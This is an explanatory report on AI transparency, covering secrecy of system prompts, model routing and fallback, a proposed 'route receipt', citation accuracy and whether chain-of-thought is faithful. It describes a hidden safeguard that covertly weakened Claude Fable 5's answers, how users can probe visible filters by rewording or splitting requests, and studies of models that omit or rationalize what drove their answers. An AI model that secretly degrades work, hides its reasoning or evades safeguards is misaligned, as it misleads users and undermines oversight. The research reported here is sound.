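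The security argument for keeping system prompts secret is weaker than it looks, because many are already public. By July 2025, more than 65,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the most popular collection. Attackers can look there, so secrecy mainly keeps the text from ordinary customers, who wouldn't know where to find it or whether to trust it. Models also follow their prompts unreliably, so a safeguard that fails as soon as someone reads it was already a poor one.

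The argument for secrecy is stronger for particular lines. If the bank's prompt listed the patterns that send an application to the fraud team, publishing them would help fraudsters, but publishing the line about cautious amounts would help customers and harm nobody. The bank could remove the fraud patterns, publish the line about cautious amounts, and mark where it had left something out.

Whether a prompt is a valuable trade secret depends on the company. Anthropic has published Claude's prompts since August 2024 and remains a leading developer, but its main asset is the model. A small firm that rents a model and adds a carefully written prompt could lose much more by publishing it. That firm would have a fair case for showing the prompt only to an auditor, but not for keeping it from everyone.

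### Four ways to disclose a prompt

| Form of disclosure | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Researchers and journalists looking for instructions that work against users | Long, and may omit tool descriptions or text added elsewhere |
| Plain-language summary | Customers deciding whether to rely on an answer | The company chooses what to mention |
| Public change history | Anyone trying to explain a sudden change in behavior | Misses any change that never reaches the public copy |
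| Confidential independent review | Companies with secrets worth keeping, and their customers | Goes out of date with the next edit, and the public must trust the auditor |

Full publication is still rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of eight leading developers, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their main products in November 2025. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and phone apps but not the API, and omit some tool descriptions. Willison (2026), writing in April, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat prompts.

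A summary can include explanations that the full text lacks. Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026), in *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, propose a "prompt card", which adapts the model card to record a prompt's purpose, the data and examples it uses, how its writers tested it, and its ethical risks. One of their examples is an app that turns football statistics into a scout's report. The app might call a Premier League player "below average", and the card can explain that this means below average for a professional. But the company writes its own card, so readers depend on the company's candour. Neumann and colleagues suggest pairing a short summary with the full text in the settings, a form of layered disclosure.

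A change history shows when instructions changed, which a summary or a single copy of the text does not. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its coding tool, Grok Build, including the main system prompt, but without earlier versions, so readers could see the current instructions but not how they had changed. Anthropic keeps its old prompts on one long web page. Willison had to split that page into dated files before he could easily compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

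Lin and colleagues favor confidential review. Companies would submit their prompts to independent auditors before release, and the auditors would issue a public certificate to those that met a common standard. Some similar arrangements for disclosure to authorities already exist. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI agree to supply the system prompt in a report on the model, and US federal procurement rules also touch on system prompts. Certification would be difficult because prompts can change quickly. xAI changed Grok's public prompt on three separate days in one week, so a certificate issued at the start of that week would have been out of date by the end of it. An auditor would need to receive every new version automatically, and the certificate would have to name the version it covers.

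The bank could reasonably combine these methods by telling customers on the screen that the assistant quotes cautious amounts, publishing a dated list of changes, and giving its auditor the full text of every version. To investigate a complaint about one answer, however, the auditor would need the text that the model received for that answer. In late 2024, Grok's prompt on X began with the user's name, account name and location, so the text differed between users. A published template wouldn't show what the software had filled in for the person who complained.

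## Routing, fallback and hidden safeguards

An auditor who has recovered the exact text behind an answer still needs to know which model received it. In the mortgage assistant, the bank's router sends simple questions to a small, cheap model and harder ones to a large model. The large model's supplier may make further choices that the bank can't see. Two customers could ask the same question under the same system prompt and get answers from different models.

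### What decides where a request goes

Many routers weigh a prompt's difficulty against cost. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock router, which predicts how well each model in a family would answer a prompt and picks one based on predicted quality and price. Microsoft's router lets the customer favor cost, quality or a balance of the two. Researchers have shown that such routers can save a lot of money with little loss of quality in some settings. But in LLMRouterBench, a 2026 benchmark that Schmalbach cites, several recent routers, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. A customer therefore can't assume that the router chose well for her question.

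A business can pay OpenAI for priority processing, but if its traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may handle some requests at the standard speed and price. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, can try another model when the first is down, is overloaded or refuses a request on content-moderation grounds. This handover, called a fallback, keeps a product working during an outage, though the substitute may be a weaker model.

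The region where a request is processed can make an answer unacceptable even when the wording is the same. Google offers a "global" connection that sends each request to any region with spare capacity. Google warns customers who have rules about location not to use it, because they can't control which region processes their requests. If the bank had promised to keep customers' data in the UK, processing it in a data center elsewhere would break that promise, even if the answer of £199,800 was correct.

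A moving alias is easier to overlook, because the change happens between requests. Google's "latest" model names always point to the newest release, and Google gives notice before it swaps the model behind them. OpenAI similarly changed the default model in ChatGPT to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. Everyone else got the new model under the same product name. A provider can also vary how much computation a model spends on a question, which can change the answer even when the version stays the same.

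A provider may also route by safety category, sending a request to a different model because of its subject. Such routing led to two disputes about transparency, one over ChatGPT and one over Claude.

### ChatGPT's routers in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which take longer to work through a problem before answering. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

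OpenAI told the public about safety routing before it started, but many subscribers seem to have learned of it only when their chats changed. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, describes complaints from people who were paying for a particular model and found ChatGPT switching them to another. They couldn't turn the routing off, and the interface didn't make clear when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". According to The Decoder, ChatGPT didn't notify people of a switch, and users had identified a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety" among the models they were switched to.

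Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models only temporarily and for single messages, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." Willison (2025) reproduced his statement on 28 September.

This is a weak form of disclosure because a user has to suspect a switch before she thinks of asking. ChatGPT also routed each message separately, so the router could have sent the question "which model are you?", a new message on a calmer subject, back to the usual model. The reply might then name the current model correctly without revealing which one had written the earlier answer. A small label on each rerouted reply would have avoided both problems. The label could name the model without giving the reason for the switch, which OpenAI might have wanted to withhold if it worried that a notice about detected distress would upset a vulnerable person.

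OpenAI later dropped part of the August router. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of 11 December 2025 that ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. The simpler routing was easier to explain, and these users could more easily predict which model would answer. But their hard questions no longer went automatically to a stronger model, which could make the answers worse.

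By October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* listed models by subscription. In ordinary chats, most paid plans used GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go used GPT-6 Luna. In ChatGPT's Work mode, however, some Plus and Pro subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra in a preset where others had GPT-6.1 Sol. This design-time information helps a subscriber find out which model her plan normally uses, but she would need a record attached to the reply to know which model wrote it.

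### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but more safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes new classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

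The announcement didn't mention another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed that one in the 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the passage at length. Unlike the others, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective at the task, and the card gave three examples of how:

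- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* adjust the numbers inside the model while it runs, which pushes its behavior in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* changes the model's behavior by training a small number of weights instead of all of them.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. In the same passage, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it expected "minimal behavioral impact" on anything except frontier development.

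According to the card, Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers itself. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model". A log of model names would have correctly listed Fable 5 for every affected answer, so an auditor would have needed a record of the intervention itself to find those answers.

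Critics objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy and apologized within two days. It amended the card on 11 June, and the changelog in Anthropic's copy lists the change to the safeguard's description. The card's safeguards section now describes only the new version, although the card still refers to the old one where it discusses the model's welfare. The original wording of the safeguards section is available in copies made by people such as Willison. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 under a US export-control directive, so neither version of the safeguard was used much before then.

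### Two complaints about one safeguard

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

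Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, considered Anthropic's visible filters frustrating but legitimate and asked why it hadn't used the same kind here. He wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

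The complaint about secrecy is the stronger of the two. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a company can reasonably enforce its terms. Anthropic (2026) also gives a safety reason in the amended card, which is that Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But neither reason requires misleading the customer. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a subtly worse design for a training system may build it, spend money running it and conclude that her own idea was bad. If the classifier flagged her by mistake, she wouldn't know to complain.

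The reversal settled only the complaint about secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Why visible safeguards are easier to probe

Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand people probing it. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

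A notice that Opus has taken over can help someone get around the safeguard. If she asks for help with a forbidden task and sees the notice, she can reword the request or split it into smaller parts until the notice stops appearing. Each attempt shows her a little more about which requests trigger the classifier. To stop her, the company has to make the classifier cover much more than the dangerous requests, so it also catches harmless ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compares the notice to an "oracle" that anyone can consult about what triggers the classifier.

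The argument is sound, although hiding the notice makes probing harder without preventing it. A skilled engineer could still detect a problem by running the code that Fable 5 wrote or comparing its answer with another model's. This would take longer and give less certain results, which may discourage some people.

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's reasoning but still thinks hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake, because of its effect on users whose answers weren't weakened. He assumes, for illustration, that a visible safeguard has to trigger ten times as often as a hidden one. In a million requests, the hidden safeguard would weaken about 300 answers, while the visible one would send about 3,000 requests to Opus. With the visible safeguard, users know whether their request was rerouted. With the hidden one, anyone who gets a disappointing answer about machine learning has a reason to suspect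 sabotage. Mowshowitz therefore judges the visible safeguard less disruptive, even though it affects more requests.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change, but gave no figure. By September 2026 the company counted frontier development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, so any increase may have been small or temporary. Its cybersecurity filters were less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but acknowledges that the filters still block some harmless work. These are all Anthropic's own assessments.

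Anthropic has since tried another way to discourage probing by charging for it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company bills for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about frontier development. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), a thousand blocked questions of 400 tokens each would cost only $4. That might matter to someone running a very large attack, but people whose requests the filter flags by mistake also pay it.

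### What users and developers see after a fallback

Anthropic's apps now show a notice when the model switches and label the reply with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, do not go to a substitute model.

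The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the mortgage assistant ran on Fable, a passage about phishing in the bank's fraud policy could trigger a fallback for a customer who had typed only her income and debts. She couldn't have guessed the cause, and to find it the bank would need to know which passages its search had returned.

Developers get a more detailed record. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a request is refused, the API switches models only if the developer has turned fallback on. Otherwise it returns the refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "frontier_llm". With fallback on, the response names the model that answered, marks where one model took over from another, gives the category that caused the change, and lists every attempt.

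A developer could still misread this record. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later messages in the conversation straight to the model that took over. Those replies have no handover marker, because no model refused on that turn. If the first reply in a conversation comes from Opus after a refusal and the next four come directly from Opus, a developer who counts only the markers will find only one of the five affected replies. She has to check the model's name and the list of attempts to find the others.

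A visible fallback also helps outside testers. Evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets testers name a fallback model in advance and reports the category when Fable refuses, so they can avoid publishing a score for "Fable 5" that includes answers from Opus. The original hidden safeguard would have given them no signal to record.

### The route receipt

Anthropic's fallback record covers one kind of routing at one company. Schmalbach proposes a more general record, the route receipt, which is attached to a single answer and briefly describes how the system routed the request. He chose the word "receipt" because a shop's receipt lists what the customer bought, when and at what price, without revealing the shop's suppliers or how it sets prices.

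Each receipt must have an identification number, the number of the request, the time and the version of the format. It must also state:

- whether the model's name was fixed, a moving alias or a router
- whether a fallback occurred
- whether a safeguard intervened
- the broad region that processed the request
- whether the answer was complete
- which details the provider has hidden

Other fields are optional, including the model requested, the model that answered, the service level, the computing effort, the tools used, and whether any of the input was cut for length.

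A provider that hides a field has to name it and give a reason, such as privacy, security or trade secrecy. Otherwise, a reader who sees no supplier listed on a receipt, for example, couldn't tell whether the provider never recorded the supplier or chose to withhold it.

The rule is weaker than it sounds because the names of the requested and answering models are both optional, and several required fields accept "unknown" or "redacted" as a value. A format checker would accept a receipt that lists an alias whose underlying version can change, omits that version and has an empty list of redactions. A bank that wanted receipts would need to require the optional fields in its contract. Even then, a receipt is the provider's own account, which outsiders can check only by testing which model answered.

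Different readers would see different parts of the same receipt:

| Reader | Would see | Wouldn't normally see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Short labels such as "search used", "fallback occurred" or "safety restriction applied" | Filter thresholds, router scores, suppliers' names |
| Developer | Request number, model or type of model, tools, number of passages retrieved, general reason for a fallback | Details that would help someone get around a filter, pricing rules |
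| Administrator | Totals, such as fallback rates, regions used and signs of probing | Exact internal routes |
| Auditor | The fullest version, with the reason for each redaction | Hidden reasoning and routing code, which no receipt contains |

Under this scheme, a customer whose answer Anthropic had deliberately weakened would have seen "safety restriction applied". Route receipts would therefore let users probe for what triggers a safeguard, as any visible safeguard does. A provider could show the safety field only to auditors, but it would have to hide the field from users on every answer. If it hid the field only when a safeguard had intervened, users could infer the intervention from the missing field.

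### A contract summary with a missing exception

Schmalbach uses an invented case to show how a receipt might help. Northstar, a legal-technology company, sells a tool that summarizes contracts. It tested the tool with a model called contract-pro-latest and was satisfied. Two months after launch, a summary describes a customer's duty to cover another party's losses as unconditional, although the contract contains an exception.

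Without a receipt, the team has a long list of suspects. The search may have missed the clause, a smaller model may have taken over, the model may have run out of its computing allowance, or the version behind the name may have changed. The receipt shortens the list:

| Entry | Value | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | contract-pro-latest, a moving alias | The version may have changed since the tests |
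| Model that answered | contract-pro-2026-04-18 | The answer came from the April version |
| Service level | Priority requested and received | Northstar got the capacity it paid for |
| Fallback | None | No substitute model took over |
| File search | One search, six passages | The team can check whether the exception was among them |
| Input | Complete | The model received all the text |
| Effort | High, completed | The model didn't run out of its allowance |
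| Safeguards | None | No filter changed the answer |

Northstar had tested the March version, contract-pro-2026-03-02. The team can now check the retrieved passages for the exception and run the same request on both versions. In Schmalbach's story, the April version shortens exceptions more aggressively. Northstar could pin the model by requesting a dated version instead of the alias. It could also add a test for this kind of exception, or extract the exceptions in a separate step.

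The receipt shows only that the version had changed. To find out whether the change caused the error, the team needs to compare the two versions, and it should run each several times because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The team also needs its own record of which version it tested and continued access to that version, neither of which the receipt provides. Providers retire old models, so an investigation that starts a year later may be unable to make the comparison.

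A receipt wouldn't have solved every problem with the mortgage assistant. In the £216,000 answer, for example, the calculation left out the car loan, but the receipt would look normal. It would show that the model used the calculator once, with no fallback, and gave a complete answer. It doesn't include the numbers the model sent to the calculator, so the bank would need the full trace to find the missing loan.

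### Partial receipts on eight platforms

In April 2026, Schmalbach also checked how much of a receipt already exists by reading the public documentation of eight platforms and software packages for running models: the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Gemini, Microsoft Foundry, OpenRouter, and the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. Most offered some useful details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon reported the level of service each request received. OpenRouter returned the name of the model that answered after a fallback. Microsoft documented its router's settings but no record of the route behind each answer. None offered one record covering the whole route that a customer could save and share.

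The survey is good evidence that providers could produce receipts without much new measurement, since they already collect many of the facts. It is weaker evidence about what customers experience. Schmalbach is an independent researcher working alone, and he maintains the specification he recommends. He relied on documentation and made no live measurements, so he can't say how often aliases change or fallbacks occur. A detail missing from the documentation may still exist in the product. He also included only platforms that documented at least one relevant feature, which probably makes the industry look more open than it is.

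Part of Schmalbach's survey is already out of date. Schmalbach found no full record of fallbacks at Anthropic, but the company now documents a fallback for requests that its classifiers decline.

He suggests testing the platforms. A researcher could send the same few questions to several moving aliases every day, save the version name returned with each answer, and count the changes. Where the provider's terms allow it, she could also trigger rate limits on purpose and see whether the response reveals the fallback. The bank could run the first test on its own supplier for very little money, but only if the supplier returns the version name. If it returned just the alias, the bank would have to infer a change from the answers.

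## Citations and reasoning text as accounts of an answer

A program adds an entry to a route receipt because an event, such as a fallback, occurred. But the model writes most of what users see about the origin of an answer. It generates the citations, and the reasoning that some products display alongside the answer, by predicting text, as it does everything else it writes.

In the mortgage assistant, the search program might log that it returned page 3 of the 2026 lending policy at 14:02. This record is wrong only if the logging failed or somebody altered the entry. The model might also write "according to the 2026 lending policy", but this is an account, which the model could write even if the search had returned nothing.

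### How an answer gets its citations

Suppose a customer asks whether her overtime counts as income. The bank's policy (fictional, like its other rules) counts half of it if she has earned overtime for at least two years.

| Step | In this example | Produced by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | "overtime income policy" | The model | The query leaves out a key word |
| Ranking | The search scores every passage and keeps the best five | Search program | The right passage comes sixth |
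| Passages | The five passages, with numbers, join the question in the model's input | The bank's software | The software cuts a passage off before the two-year condition |
| Text | "Half of your overtime counts." | The model | The model drops the condition |
| Citation | The model adds "[2]", which the app turns into a link | The model, then the app | The model picks the wrong number |

A general chatbot's citations can leave out most of what its web search returned. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed chat histories donated by 613 people. When ChatGPT searched the web, it made about three queries per question, received about 43 results and cited 13% of them.

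A citation can fail in three main ways. The page may not exist, which can happen if the model writes a web address instead of choosing a numbered passage. The page may be real but missing from the search results, in which case the model probably produced the address from its training and didn't read the page for this answer. Or the search may have returned the page, but the page doesn't support the claim.

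Good software can prevent some of these failures. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, mention an Anthropic service for developers that returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document. A reader can then go straight to the passage but must still judge whether it supports the claim.

### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores that researchers still use. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. (A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence needs it, together with its other citations, for full support.)

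Here is a short answer from the mortgage assistant:

| Sentence | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We multiply your income after debts by 4.5." | [1], [2] | Yes, each of them does |
| "All of your overtime counts." | [3] | No, the page says half |
| "You need a deposit of at least 10%." | None | No |
| "Our offers last six months." | [4] | Yes |

Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. The sentence about the deposit may well be true, but it lowers recall because the customer can't check it.

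Judging an answer requires both recall and precision. A model that cited every page it could find for every sentence would get high recall but very low precision. If it cited only [4], it would get 100% precision but 25% recall.

Neither score measures whether the model used the right source. In the £177,600 answer, the assistant applied last year's policy. A sentence giving the old multiple of 4, with a link to that policy, would score perfectly on both.

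Liu and colleagues asked people to rate answers from four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations.

### What recent studies found

Newer studies show which failures are common, but we can't tell from them whether citations have improved since 2023 because they use different questions, graders and definitions.

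Invented pages are the easiest to detect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. It classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this test, 3% to 13% of all cited links were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rates of both dead and invented links.

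The archive doesn't hold every page, so this test can misclassify an obscure real page as invented. Amani and colleagues used a similar method and classified only 1–2% of citations as invented. The true rate may be lower, because some of those addresses came from the search results, and a search engine rarely returns a page that never existed. They also found that at most about 5% of cited pages were missing from the search results.

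Developers can fix most dead links with little effort. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program to check links while writing, the share of links that didn't open fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10–20%, often because a site blocked it or charged for access.

Unsupported claims are much more common than broken links. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models the same 130 research questions and checked each cited claim against the linked page. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page may therefore trust a claim that the page doesn't support.

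Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A model did the grading and counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the citation may not have been meant to cover all of them. The researchers tested the models in a research agent they built themselves, so the finished ChatGPT or Claude products might do better or worse.

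Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated finished products' answers about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The products were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their work, but they also reported progress. According to the EBU, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own tests.

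A report can also overstate its evidence even if each citation supports part of what it claims. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with all the evidence in the cited pages, for and against. At least 22% of conclusions were materially too strong in each of seven systems, and the figure was 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These judgments also came from a model, and a human checker agreed with only 62% of its criticisms, so the true rates may be lower.

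One cause may be that the systems cited pages they had not opened. In logs from two of them, GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna mostly worked from search excerpts of about 585 characters, which could easily leave out the two-year condition on overtime. When the researchers gave Luna the full pages and told it to match its claims to the evidence, its share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12%. The same two changes reduced Sonnet 5's share from 61% to 25%. Either change alone helped much less.

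### Correct citations to sources the model didn't use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a citation can be correct without being faithful. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that passage. A model may write an answer from what it learned in training and then attach whichever passage looks closest. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

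In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated their experiment with a small open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer onto the end of an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

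The citation moved in this way for 14–15% of claims in two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% in a third set and 3% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited the altered passage without the extra words, which the original experiment hadn't done. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

A correct citation is enough for a customer who only wants to check a claim, but an auditor who wants to know where the answer came from needs a faithful one. Suppose the model learned the 4.5 multiple in training and cites the bank's policy only because it gives the same figure. If the bank then lowers the multiple to 4, the model might continue to quote 4.5 while linking to the new policy, and the bank could not have foreseen this from the earlier answers.

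### Full reasoning, summaries and hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Companies differ in how much of it they show. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists the apps for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Mistral's Magistral as displaying the full text. It lists ChatGPT and the Claude app, for the 2025 model Claude Opus 4, as displaying a summary. A provider can also return the reasoning only in encrypted form, which developers cannot read.

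Companies summarize the reasoning text partly because it can be very long and can contain sensitive material. The mortgage assistant's reasoning, for example, might repeat confidential lines from its system prompt. A company may also worry that competitors will train models on the reasoning.

A summary of a model's reasoning text describes that text, which is itself an account of how the model reached its answer. If the summary doesn't mention a customer's car loan, she can't tell whether the model overlooked the loan or the summary left it out.

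### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Even the full reasoning text may not show why the model gave its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call reasoning text faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. Nobody can check that completely, so researchers usually test whether the text mentions one factor they know changed the answer.

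Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a common version of the test:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, but add a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledgements divided by the number of switches. Young tested 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgements in 7,161 of 10,276 switches, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

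Anthropic researchers used the same kind of test in 2025 and found much lower rates of acknowledging hints, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training made a model rely on the hints more, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. His hints were more explicit, his judge counted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

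These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. When Young scored the same reasoning with a second method, the rate for one Qwen model rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, so these percentages are not fixed properties of a model. Still, both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others, mentioning a stolen answer key 79% of the time but a claim about what they had answered before only 36% of the time. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) covers eleven models and corrects for how often each would have picked the hinted answer anyway. All eleven sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, but all except one rarely did so with complex hints, which a model has to work through before it can use them. Reasoning text may therefore be a better guide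 to long calculations, where the model needs the intermediate steps, than to simple influences such as a suggested answer.

Young also searched the reasoning texts and final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young thinks that models suppress the information. In many cases, though, the words may be missing simply because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

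Hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite research suggesting that hint tests can overstate the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd responses to ordinary requests, then edited those requests and reran them many times. Google's Gemma 3 misread a small program that picks random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The old names of two inputs had caused most of the errors, because when the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread the program once in 30 attempts. Most of these experiments used models without displayed reasoning, but the researchers also tested reasoning models and found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict from the reasoning text.

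A model's description of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who studied its internals found that it combined an estimate of the total with a more exact calculation, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. In other cases, a model wrote down a wrong intermediate figure and then used the right one without comment.

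Barez and colleagues consider reasoning text useful, after checking, when it merely leaves out a shortcut, but actively misleading when it gives a false reason for an answer. They worry that people rely on it unchecked. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers, they estimated that 217 had methods or safety claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Checking an account against the log

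If the bank's software logs which passages the search returned and what text reached the model, an auditor can check a citation with four questions:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Did the search return it?
3. Did the model receive the relevant passage, or only a short excerpt?
4. Does the text it received support the sentence?

The log should keep the text itself as well as the web address, since pages change and disappear.

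Amani and colleagues used the donated chat histories to make similar checks on real products. They split answers into separate claims and used a model to compare each claim with the relevant pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, and another citation in the same answer supported some of the rest. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. For at least 15–20%, the researchers found no support. Users can't tell these last two groups apart because neither has a supporting citation, yet the claims with no support also scored lowest for factual accuracy.

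Logs can also show which component introduced an error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. They compared each agent's output with the text it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that took notes made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the agent that assembled the final report. Yet the assembling agent introduced 85% of the errors in the finished reports, because many of the faulty notes were never used in them. Most of its errors were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers told it not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of notes, which raised citation recall by about five percentage points. Without the intermediate text, a developer might have tried to fix the note-taking agent instead.

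A retrieval log shows what the model received but not what it relied on. To investigate that, the bank can remove a passage, run the question several times and see whether the answer changes, much as Karvonen and colleagues did. Their full investigations cost about $1–2 each, so a bank could afford to do this for a disputed answer but probably not for every answer.

For everyday use, a citation is best treated as a suggestion of where to check a claim. The customer who got the £177,600 answer could have noticed the problem straight away from a link labeled "Lending policy 2025".

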